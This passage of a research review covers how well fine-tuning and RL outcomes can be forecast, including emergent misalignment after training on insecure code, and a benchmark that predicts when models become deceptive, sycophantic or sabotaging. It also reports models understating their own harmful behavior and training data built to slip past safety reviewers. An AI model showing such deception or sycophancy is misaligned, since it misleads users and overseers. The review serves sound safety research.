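Luo, Wang and Tang also derive a limit on how quickly a longer trial can reduce the uncertainty. After t steps, the forecaster still doesn't know which examples the later batches will contain. Each later step k moves the weights by a random amount proportional to its step size η_k, so the remaining variance is roughly proportional to the sum of η_k² over the rest of the run. If the step size shrinks as k^(−ρ), with ρ between ½ and 1, this gives

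V_opt(c) ≳ K c^(−α), where α = 2ρ − 1

Here V_opt is the optimization variance and K is a constant. Luo, Wang and Tang call this curve an envelope because the uncertainty can't fall faster than it in the long run. When ρ = 1, doubling the length of the trial at best halves the remaining variance. When ρ = 0.75, halving the variance takes a trial four times as long.

The derivation assumes that training has settled near a good solution and continues indefinitely. Real fine-tuning runs are short, and many reduce the step size linearly to zero. With that schedule, the same sum is proportional to (1 − t/T)³ for a run of T steps, so 73% of the variance is still to come a tenth of the way through and 12.5% halfway through. This is only a rough guide because later steps can also cancel earlier noise, but it suggests that a short trial misses most of the random variation in a run.

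If compute has a price, the best trial length follows from the envelope. Let λ be the cost of one step and γ the amount of squared error that one unit of cost is worth. The forecaster should stop when another step would cost more than it gains, at

c* = (αK / γλ)^(1/(α+1))

With K = 100 and γλ = 0.01, this gives 100 steps when α = 1 and about 290 when α = 0.5.

A trial adds information only if it shows something about the final score that the dataset and the starting model do not already reveal. Researchers can test this by adding trial features to a predictor that already has the dataset features. TuneAhead passes, since its error fell from 3.50 to 1.47 points. Luo, Wang and Tang expect the answer to depend on the task, and they describe three regimes:

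- **Static-sufficient:** the data and model largely settle the outcome, so a trial adds little. Their example is judging the sentiment of movie reviews.
- **Dynamic-critical:** the outcome is predictable, but only after a long trial. Their example is grade-school mathematics problems.
- **Noise-dominant:** the outcome stays uncertain however long the trial. They expect this when labels are wrong or ambiguous.

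To test these ideas, they repeated trials 1,500 times for each task and length, and measured how much the results varied. The variation fell quickly for some tasks and slowly for others. But they adjusted the curves so that none could rise, and they used the same fitted curves to assign tasks to regimes and then to compare the regimes. The clear separation between regimes in their plots is therefore not independent evidence.

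The noise-dominant regime also fits the definition poorly. Wrong labels may lower a model's score without making the score hard to predict, and someone who had watched the whole run would be uncertain only about the randomness of the test.

Emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code would probably count as dynamic-critical, because in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs it took time to appear and sometimes depended on the random seed.

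### Choosing among pre-trained models

A developer may also want to know which of several starting models will be best after fine-tuning. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* They made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pre-training with different training objectives, data mixes and learning rates. They then fine-tuned every variant on commonsense reasoning and on answering questions, both with retrieved documents and from memory. The task was to predict which variant in each of the 1,225 possible pairs would score higher.

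| Forecast | Commonsense | With documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower perplexity wins | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Lower perplexity when filling gaps in a text wins | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Better answers with documents, given five examples in the prompt, wins | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Learned comparison | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Higher pre-training learning rate wins | 72% | 79% | 78% |

Predictions based on perplexity were wrong about two-thirds of the time, much worse than chance. The variant with the worst perplexity had the best commonsense score.

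The learned comparison is a LightGBM model that receives five measurements of each variant. Zeng and colleagues fitted it to pairs from 30 variants and tested it on pairs from the other 20, repeating this with 20 random splits. On the same test variants, the best single measurement was right 69%, 72% and 68% of the time on the three tasks, and the learned comparison did better on two of them. It was close to chance on the 20% of pairs with the most similar scores and about 90% accurate on the 20% with the largest differences. The best variant was always among the top seven or eight in its ranking, so it would be more useful for making a shortlist of variants than for picking the best one.

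The last row of the table comes from applying a simple rule to the scores that Zeng and colleagues published, and does not appear in their paper. The rule picks the variant with the higher learning rate, or flips a coin if the rates are equal. It does about as well as the learned comparison, though the percentages aren't strictly comparable because the rule was scored on all the pairs. Nobody fixed the rule before seeing the results, and it would surely fail at very high rates. But its accuracy shows that the learned comparison may mostly be detecting the learning rate. For all seven training objectives, moving from the lowest rate to the highest worsened perplexity and improved fine-tuned scores on all three tasks. The best single measurement also separates the variants by learning rate. Of the 14 variants with the two highest rates, 13 scored above 39 on it, and none of the other 36 reached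 38.

Holding out whole variants is a stricter test than TuneAhead's random split, but all 50 variants come from the same original model. Two pairs of variants also have identical published results on every measure, so the training set could contain a copy of a test case. Earlier studies found that as models grow, lower perplexity goes with better results after fine-tuning, so a predictor that learned the opposite from these 50 variants could fail badly when comparing models of different sizes.

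### When the same data does and does not misalign a model

Schreiber and Goldstein studied a disposition, but they had far fewer cases and computed correlations rather than fitting a full predictor. After training on insecure code, model size and misalignment had a correlation of 0.67, but this depends heavily on the largest models, including the two open ones that became misaligned under both seeds. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation in their published results is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance in such a small sample. After training on reckless medical advice, the correlation was 0.90.

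Size also can't predict differences between two versions of the same model. Fine-tuning on the insecure code lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score on a ten-point alignment scale by 3.7 points more than fine-tuning on secure code did. The difference was 1.8 points for the base version, which has the same 671 billion parameters.

A model's alignment before training seems to indicate how sensitive it is to fine-tuning in general, rather than to insecure code in particular. Models that started out more aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (r = −0.60), but starting alignment barely predicted the difference between the insecure and secure runs (r = −0.15).

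The number of training steps made a large difference. For each of the seven combinations of model and seed that ended up misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved copy that was not significantly less aligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five cases, that copy had already learned at least 90% of the insecure-code task. In the other two, it had learned 75% and 87%. The safe stopping point ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40, and for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer would therefore have to test saved copies during the run rather than rely on a fixed number of steps.

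Early stopping has limits. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, and the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts. Early stopping also failed for reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared when models had learned 39% of the task on average, and no saved copy stayed aligned after learning 90% of it.

Still, the same starting model and dataset can produce an aligned model at step 8 and a misaligned one at step 40. A forecast is therefore incomplete if it ignores the training recipe, including the number of steps and the learning rate. TuneAhead accounts for the learning rate and batch size only through the trial. Its dataset features are the same for every recipe, which may explain part of its 3.50-point error when it uses only those features.

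### The studies against the checklist from drug chemistry

| Study | Starting models | What was new in the test | Did the researchers change the supposed cause and train again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TuneAhead* | One, plus two with their own predictors | Individual runs, probably on familiar kinds of data | Once, with several changes together |
| Luo, Wang and Tang | Five | Nothing, for the regimes | No |
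| Zeng and colleagues | 50 variants of one model | Variants of the same model | No |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 13 | A second training subject | Yes, for the learning rate and the number of steps |

None of the four studies reports a label-scrambling test. The omission matters more for correlations across 13 models than for TuneAhead, where it matters least because a chance fit to hundreds of training runs would be unlikely to predict the test runs so well.

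*TuneAhead* reports one retraining test, on a run that scored 20.2% on the exam. The factors that lowered the predicted score most were an unstable loss, many near-duplicates and many outliers. Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimizer, and removed duplicates and outliers, and the score rose to 48.7%. Because they made all the changes at once, the result doesn't show which of them helped, or whether lowering the learning rate alone would have been enough.

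*TuneAhead* might also fall short of the OECD's second principle, that another team should be able to compute the same forecast. It defines outliers in two ways that can give very different numbers. Under one definition, at most a ninth of the examples can be outliers, yet the median share for successful runs is 41%. The learning rates are 0.00001 to 0.00003 in the description of the experiments but 0.0002 and 0.0003 in the detailed results.

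These problems can be fixed, and 1,300 runs would be enough for a much stricter test on new data sources. Testing on new starting models requires results from many models, which the benchmark in the next section uses to test forecasts of misalignment.

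## A forecasting benchmark for misalignment

In September 2026, Chen and colleagues released AlignmentForecastBench, which tests whether forecasters can predict misalignment when both the starting model and the dataset are new to them. Each question names a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure mode clearly more common. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

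### When a failure mode counts as having emerged

Ten of the datasets each teach one failure mode in one subject. In one, for example, the assistant enthusiastically agrees with bad business ideas. GPT-4o drafted the flawed answers, and GPT-5 kept those that showed the flaw but would probably pass a safety reviewer's check. Six datasets of accurate questions and answers serve as benign controls. The other 16 are samples of ordinary assistant training data, ten of them with flawed examples mixed in.

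To measure a failure mode, Chen and colleagues use 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer out of four. A model answers every question 20 times, and its score is the share of misaligned answers. The failure mode counts as having emerged if the fine-tuned model meets two conditions:

1. Its score is significantly higher than the starting model's in a paired test across the 200 questions (p < 0.05).
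2. The average rise is larger than a floor τ = μ + Kσ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six benign datasets cause in the same model on the same failure mode. K is set for each model so that at most about 5% of benign runs left out of the calculation exceed the floor.

The first condition is too weak because with 200 questions a rise of half a percentage point can be significant. If benign training raises a model's deception score by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2, the floor is 1.0 point (0.4 + 2 × 0.3), so a rise of 0.8 points does not count.

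Other studies show why a floor is necessary. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on several ordinary, benign datasets, and the usual test classed the results as emergent misalignment. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on unusual but harmless preferences. The standard grader marked 4.5% to 5.9% of their coherent answers as misaligned, about the same rate as some studies report after training on malicious data.

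The floor is close to zero for models that benign training barely affects. As a result, 15% of the failure modes that emerged after training on the other datasets rose by less than 1 point. A correct "yes" therefore does not mean that the change is large enough to matter to a developer.

### How new the test cases are

Chen and colleagues fitted their forecasters to results from the 12 weaker models and tested them on the five strongest, using nine datasets they had left out of the fitting. This is a stricter test than any in the previous section, but the test cases are not entirely new. For example, the test set includes GPT-4.1, whose smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and nano, are in the training set. Six of the nine test datasets are versions of the same chat collection, UltraChat.

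The 426 test questions also come from only 27 fine-tuning runs, with up to 16 per run. The published standard error treats the questions as independent, so it is probably too small. The spread of results across 200 random splits that also held out both models and datasets is a better guide to the uncertainty. The best forecaster's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82.

### How the forecasters did

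| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, forecasting its own change | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model, Inkling, fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| The failure mode's base rate alone | 0.713 |
| Three frontier models, also shown weaker models' results | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the decomposed forecaster's four signals | 0.785 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 |

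The prompted models received a definition of the failure mode, sample questions, 100 training examples, the target model's starting score and the rule for emergence. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.653. Giving two of the models 200 or 350 examples did not improve their forecasts. People may find such forecasts hard too. Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours that before announcing emergent misalignment, his team asked people to predict the experiment's result, and those people did not expect it.

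Results from weaker models helped all three forecasters that received them. Most of the gain came from the first result, so a developer could get much of the benefit by training one cheap model on the same data. The decomposed forecaster did better than these three, even though it used no training runs on the test datasets. Chen and colleagues did not try adding the weaker models' results to it as a fifth signal, which seems an obvious way to improve it.

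Training Inkling on the outcomes of past runs raised its score from 0.553 to 0.682, while training it on its own written reasoning lowered the score to 0.542. The second method was at a disadvantage because the researchers kept only reasoning that led to a good forecast. Inkling rarely predicted emergence, so few examples of it remained in the training data. Still, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for models predicting which research ideas would work. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on past results raised its accuracy from about 52% to 77%, while training it on its own reasoning did not help.

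Given the same signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well as the decomposed forecaster, but its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the 0.17 from answering "22%" every time. The decomposed forecaster scored 0.134, so its fitted formula mainly improved the probabilities rather than the ranking.

### The four signals and a worked forecast

The decomposed forecaster combines four numbers:

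- **Base rate (α):** how often the failure mode emerged in the training runs.
- **Coherence (γ):** how consistently the data pushes a model toward this failure mode. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the report to give a rating from 0 to 100. The forecaster averages five such ratings.
- **Breadth (B):** the highest coherence rating that the dataset receives for any failure mode.
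- **Model probe (b):** how often the starting model already chooses the misaligned answer for this failure mode.

Chen and colleagues included breadth because data that strongly teaches one failure mode often causes others too. Breadth had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged.

A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability. Each signal enters as the number of standard deviations above or below its average in the training set:

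log-odds = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on flawed business advice and predict how this will affect its sycophancy. The base rate, coherence and breadth are each one standard deviation above average, and the probe is half a standard deviation below.

| Term | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | | | −1.97 |
| Base rate | +1.0 | +0.96 | +0.96 |
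| Coherence | +1.0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Breadth | +1.0 | +2.40 | +2.40 |
| Model probe | −0.5 | −0.19 | +0.10 |
| Total | | | +0.99 |

The forecast is 1/(1 + e^(−0.99)), or 73%. If the dataset were benign, with coherence and breadth one standard deviation below average, the forecast would be 6%. Switching to a starting model whose probe is one standard deviation higher would only lower the original forecast from 73% to 69%.

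Coherence and breadth have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can raise one weight and lower the other with little effect on its forecasts. The negative weight on coherence therefore doesn't mean that coherent bad data is safer. When both signals rise by one standard deviation, the log-odds rise by 1.90.

### What each signal contributes

Chen and colleagues refitted the formula with some of the signals removed. They also calculated AUROC separately within each failure mode and within each dataset. (The full formula scores 0.797 here instead of 0.801 because they fitted it to slightly less data.)

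| Signals | All questions | Within a failure mode | Within a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| Base rate and probe | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| All except coherence | 0.802 | 0.800 | 0.842 |

The base rate alone beats every frontier model given only the standard prompt, because some failure modes emerge much more often than others. But it contains no information about the dataset or the model. It gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure mode, such as deception, so within a failure mode it scores exactly 0.500 and can't help a developer choose between two datasets.

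Within a failure mode, the probe gives a score of 0.700, and reading the data raises it to about 0.80. But Chen and colleagues credit the data with all of the forecaster's ability to rank cases within a failure mode. The probe has the same value for every dataset, so it can only help to tell models apart. Its effect is also uncertain, because it is not statistically significant after accounting for similarities between cases that share a dataset (p = 0.09).

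Only the probe depends on the starting model, so the researchers describe their system as mostly an estimator of how hazardous a dataset is. Such an estimate is useful for screening data, but it leaves out much of what determines the outcome. In their analysis of the training runs, differences between datasets accounted for 33% of the variation in outcomes and differences between models for 19%. Up to 40% came from datasets affecting some models differently than others, though this figure includes noise.

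Removing breadth while keeping coherence gave the highest score, 0.809. The difference is well within the uncertainty, but this version makes more sense because, with the published weights, a dataset that teaches sycophancy gets a slightly lower forecast for sycophancy than for an equally common failure mode that it does not teach.

### Why the probe's sign reverses

The probe alone scored 0.410, which is worse than guessing, because a high starting score means the opposite when compared across failure modes from what it means within a single failure mode.

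Failure modes with higher starting scores tend to emerge more often. For example, models might choose the sycophantic answer 6% of the time before training and the sabotaging answer 1% of the time, and sycophancy might also emerge more often. A formula that uses only the probe would then predict more emergence from higher scores. Within a single failure mode, however, the runs in which it emerged tended to start slightly lower. If two models choose the sycophantic answer 2% and 5% of the time, and training brings both to 8%, the first gains 6 points and the second gains 3. If emergence requires a gain of at least 4 points, only the first counts.

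The probe's weight becomes negative once the formula includes the base rate, which already accounts for the differences between failure modes. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to how they define emergence, since a higher starting score makes the gain smaller. The negative weight doesn't show that well-behaved models are more vulnerable.

They also present the probe as the closest substitute they could run for the activation method of Wang and colleagues, which needs access to the weights. It is a poor substitute because it never uses the training data, so its score of 0.410 is little evidence against methods that measure how the starting model responds to that data.

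### Why a linear formula did better on stronger models

Chen and colleagues also tried random forests, boosted decision trees and a small neural network in place of the logistic regression. These more flexible methods did better on the validation set, with an AUROC of up to 0.95, compared with 0.92 for the logistic regression. On the stronger models in the test set, the logistic regression did better, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for the flexible methods.

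The validation set contained new datasets but only the 12 weaker models used for fitting. A flexible method can learn quirks of those models, such as a narrow range of probe values in which failures happened to be common. Learning these quirks raises its validation score, but other models may not share them. The logistic regression fits only five numbers, so it is less able to learn them.

To choose a method without using the test set, the researchers left out each of the 12 models in turn, fitted every method to the other 11, and predicted the missing one. The logistic regression scored highest at 0.80, but the others scored between 0.78 and 0.80. With only five test models, there is little evidence that linear formulas are better in general.

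The drop from 0.92 on the validation set to about 0.80 on the test set matters more. The choice of datasets may explain some of it, but a study that tested its forecaster only on familiar models could easily have reported the higher number.

### What the outcome measure leaves out

Developers care about what a model does in conversation, which multiple-choice questions measure indirectly. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without answer options. The format changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on several tests. The largest gap was for sycophancy, where models looked 19.6 points safer without the options. Part of the gap may come from grading, because a language model judged the open answers.

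A constant gap between a model's multiple-choice answers and its behavior in conversations would do little harm, since the benchmark measures the change in a score. The problem would be serious if fine-tuning changed one but not the other. The benchmark paper's data-filtering experiments show some sign of this, since the gains on multiple-choice questions did not clearly carry over to conversations. The questions could also miss models like those of Dubiński and colleagues, which misbehave mainly when a prompt resembles their training data.

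A second difficulty is that misaligned models differ in how they misbehave. In November 2026, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that scores eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. If a behavior's rate goes from r to r′, its shift is

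Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

A rise from 50% to 75% is thus a shift of 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

Domingues and colleagues compared these shifts with the usual misalignment rate, based on eight questions from the original emergent misalignment study. The rate tracked the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was much less informative about which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference in any one behavior had a median of 0.28. Testing the same model on different samples of questions produced a difference of only 0.07. Training on insecure code gave an average rate of zero on the eight questions, yet it shifted discrimination by 0.18.

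The formula makes some of these differences look larger than they are. Deception showed the largest difference in 63% of the pairs with a gap above 0.20. Its rate before training was already 46% to 70%, so the formula multiplies any change in it by about two to three. Even so, the results suggest that forecasters should predict each behavior separately. The version of the decomposed forecaster without coherence can't do this well, because it ranks a given model's failure modes in almost the same order whatever the dataset.

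EMERGE also shows that the starting model can matter a lot. The average shift over the 13 datasets ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, with no clear relationship to size. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on capability tests, so some of its shift may reflect general damage. Qwen's unusual architecture may explain its small shift, because LoRA changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. None of the decomposed forecaster's four signals would capture that. Domingues and colleagues used one random seed per run, so the exact ranking of the models is uncertain.

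### Asking the model to forecast itself

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gave some support to the idea that a model has information about itself that no outsider can see. After GPT-4o was trained on examples of its own behavior, its accuracy in predicting properties of its answers rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The target models in AlignmentForecastBench scored only 0.448 when they forecast how fine-tuning would change them, but they were weaker than the other forecasters, so the low score may simply reflect less skill at forecasting.

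Models seem to predict even their current behavior poorly. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how they would behave on nine tests. When the models were given only a description of each test, the average correlation between their predicted and actual behavior was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when they were given the exact questions, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The measured behavior of other models was the best predictor, at 0.53. This fits the benchmark's finding that forecasters improve when they see weaker models' results. The models also understated their own harmful behavior, so a model's prediction that training will not corrupt it deserves little weight.

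Another approach is to put some of the training examples in the starting model's prompt and observe how it answers other questions. This takes little compute, but a prompt can have quite different effects from training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) found that models given the same information in both ways often generalized more flexibly from the prompt. Testing with a prompt could therefore overestimate how far a behavior will spread after training. Kaplan's experiment with medical advice, described earlier, showed the opposite error, since harmful examples in the prompt had almost none of the effect that training had.

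The result also depends on how the prompt presents the examples. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same harmful answers could cause broad misalignment when the prompt presented them as behavior to continue, but almost none when it presented them as documents to consult. Some models showed no such difference. A developer would have to choose a format without knowing which best imitates training.

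One proposal is to train a model to make up for this difference:

1. Fine-tune separate copies of the starting model on, for example, 50 datasets.
2. Ask each copy questions on other subjects and record its answers.
3. Train another copy, the forecaster, to give the same answers when its prompt contains examples from the corresponding dataset.

To check a new dataset, the developer would put examples from it in the forecaster's prompt and ask any question. The developer wouldn't need a fixed list of failure modes, and the answers would show what the misbehavior might look like. Early trials with small models have had some success on fairly predictable changes, such as bad career advice leading to bad financial advice, but have not included changes that would surprise a person.

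Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model to predict its own behavior also changes that behavior. Developers can avoid this problem by using a forecaster separate from the model they plan to fine-tune. The larger obstacle is the number of fine-tuning runs required, since each dataset provides only one example of how training data changes a model.

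## Reinforcement learning and the evidence from released models

The forecasts in the last section all started from a dataset that a person or a language model could read. In reinforcement learning (RL), a forecaster has only prompts and a grader, and so has to rely more on measurements of the starting model. The question of how much those measurements can reveal became public in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a safety threshold.

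### Pre-training loss as a safety threshold

Pre-training loss is the average loss of a purely pre-trained model on text it has not seen. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published this loss for the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use this loss, or the equivalent perplexity, as a shared measure of progress. They would agree on limits and cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

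There is a good case for the measure because it sums up broad ability in one number, does not saturate as exams do, and is available before RL begins. It might also give early warning of abilities that nobody is testing for. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best unreleased model has a loss of 0.732. The forecast is thus about general capability. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

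Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He released Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main drawback is that loss leaves out RL. The table shows the figures behind this objection, as reported by 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks.

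| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL.

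Pachocki had anticipated this. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, his post lists advances outside pre-training among the proposal's four weaknesses, and the proposed limits would also use "other measurements". The two scientists therefore disagree mostly about how much weight to give loss.

Jared Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. The third objection is that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies toward heavier RL on smaller models, which might make those models less aligned.

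### What the released figures can show

The table shows that pre-training loss does not determine a model's final score, but it doesn't show how much of the difference RL caused. The o1 and o3 models reason at length before they answer, which GPT-4o does not, and companies also change their data and tools between releases. To isolate the effect of RL, researchers would have to apply different amounts of it to the same pre-trained model and let every version reason for the same amount of time.

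Jared Kaplan also picked cases in which loss fails. 机器之心 gives the loss and score for ten Claude models, including three unreleased ones, and the correlation between the two is −0.98. Among the seven models from 2026, it is −0.95. So Pachocki is right that loss tracks capability. But nearly everything about these models improved over the same period, and sorting them by date alone would give almost the same order.

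Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate loss from time. Using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he fitted a formula of the form

ECI score = a − b × (loss of the pre-trained model) + c × (release date)

Its R² was 0.90. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. If the same held at the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

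Two numbers known before RL thus account for most of the variation in scores after it. The formula is less useful for forecasting than this suggests, because Ivanov fitted and scored it on the same 19 models, and the release date stands in for every improvement other than loss, including longer reasoning. The formula also predicts a model's final score, not its gain from RL. A strong pre-trained model will probably still be strong after RL, so a formula can predict final scores well without showing much about what RL changed.

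Losses are also hard to compare between companies because their tokenizers differ. If a passage has a total loss of 90, a tokenizer that splits it into 100 tokens gives a loss of 0.90 per token, and one that splits it into 125 gives 0.72, even though the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Ivanov corrected for this and also found that the choice of text made little difference. That finding partly answers the complaint that OpenAI measured its losses only on its own code.

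The relation between loss and capability has also changed over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier RL arrived. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026. ECI scores have not sped up to match. A forecaster using the pre-2024 relation would have predicted too little progress for the next two years. Updating the relation to fit those years would then have led them to predict too much for 2026.

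Part of this may be a measurement error. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens for the same text, each token carries more information, and the resulting higher loss per token would hide some of the progress.

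### Which starting models gain most from RL

Controlled experiments avoid many of these problems because the researchers choose the starting models and give them the same RL. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) trained two open models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5 and 9. After identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

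Before RL, Qwen checked its results, went back after a mistake, set intermediate goals, or worked backward from the target more often than Llama did. With only two models, any other difference between them could also have explained why Qwen did better after RL. To test whether these behaviors were the cause, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on examples that showed them. After the same RL, Llama then did about as well as Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as examples with right ones, provided they showed the behaviors.

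This is one of the few results in the field that passes the last test on the checklist from drug chemistry, but nobody has shown that counting these behaviors predicts the size of the gain across many models and tasks.

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RL, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy after the supervised stage, which developers often use to pick a model, did not reliably predict accuracy after RL. Some models with better scores after the supervised stage ended up worse than models trained with RL alone.

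The loss on held-out reasoning examples and pass@k for a large k both predicted the outcome better than accuracy did, raising R² and the rank correlation by up to 0.5. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

A simple case shows why pass@k should help. Suppose two models each score 50% on 100 problems. Model A always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem half of the time. With eight attempts per problem, A's pass@8 is still 50%, but B's is 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%. The RL method in these experiments, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far its grade is above or below the group's average. A's answers to a problem all get the same grade, so GRPO gives it no training signal. With eight answers per problem, B gets a mixture of right and wrong answers on about 99% of the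 problems.

Model B's advantage depends on the training problems, so a forecaster should measure pass@k, and probably loss too, on problems like those in the run. Kang and colleagues measured loss on reasoning examples, for models about to receive similar training. Loss on general text was a misleading guide in the DeepMind study of 50 model variants, though that study used supervised fine-tuning.

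### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens old ones

If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally, pass@k before training sets a rough ceiling on the result. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) presents evidence for this. Models trained with RL solved more problems than their starting models on the first attempt, but the starting models solved more when both were given many attempts, often hundreds.

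Such a reversal can happen with just two problems. Suppose the starting model solves each one 10% of the time. Its accuracy is 10%, and with 64 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero, accuracy rises to 45%, but pass@64 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Large values of k can make the starting model look more capable than it is, however. Answers on the AIME, a mathematics contest that researchers often use as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random would hit the right one at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions, so luck does not explain all the correct answers.

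Longer training has given a different result. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, researchers at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model was weak, and small or negative where it was already strong.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue offered a way to reconcile these findings in December 2025, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They used artificial problems so they knew exactly what their models had seen in pre-training. RL raised pass@128 only when pre-training had left room for improvement and the RL problems were difficult but not out of reach. A starting model's success rate on each training problem may therefore predict the effect of RL better than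 its average benchmark score.

The 2026 figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show that capability scores can rise a great deal while pre-training loss stays the same. They don't settle the debate, because these scores don't measure what the starting model could have done in several hundred attempts.

### Dispositions after RL

All of these predictors are for capabilities. For dispositions, Jared Kaplan's post contains one suggestive comparison. Anthropic post-trained four Claude models in the same batch and then ran automated audits that score misaligned behavior (lower is better). 机器之心 reports 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with stronger pre-training behaved better.

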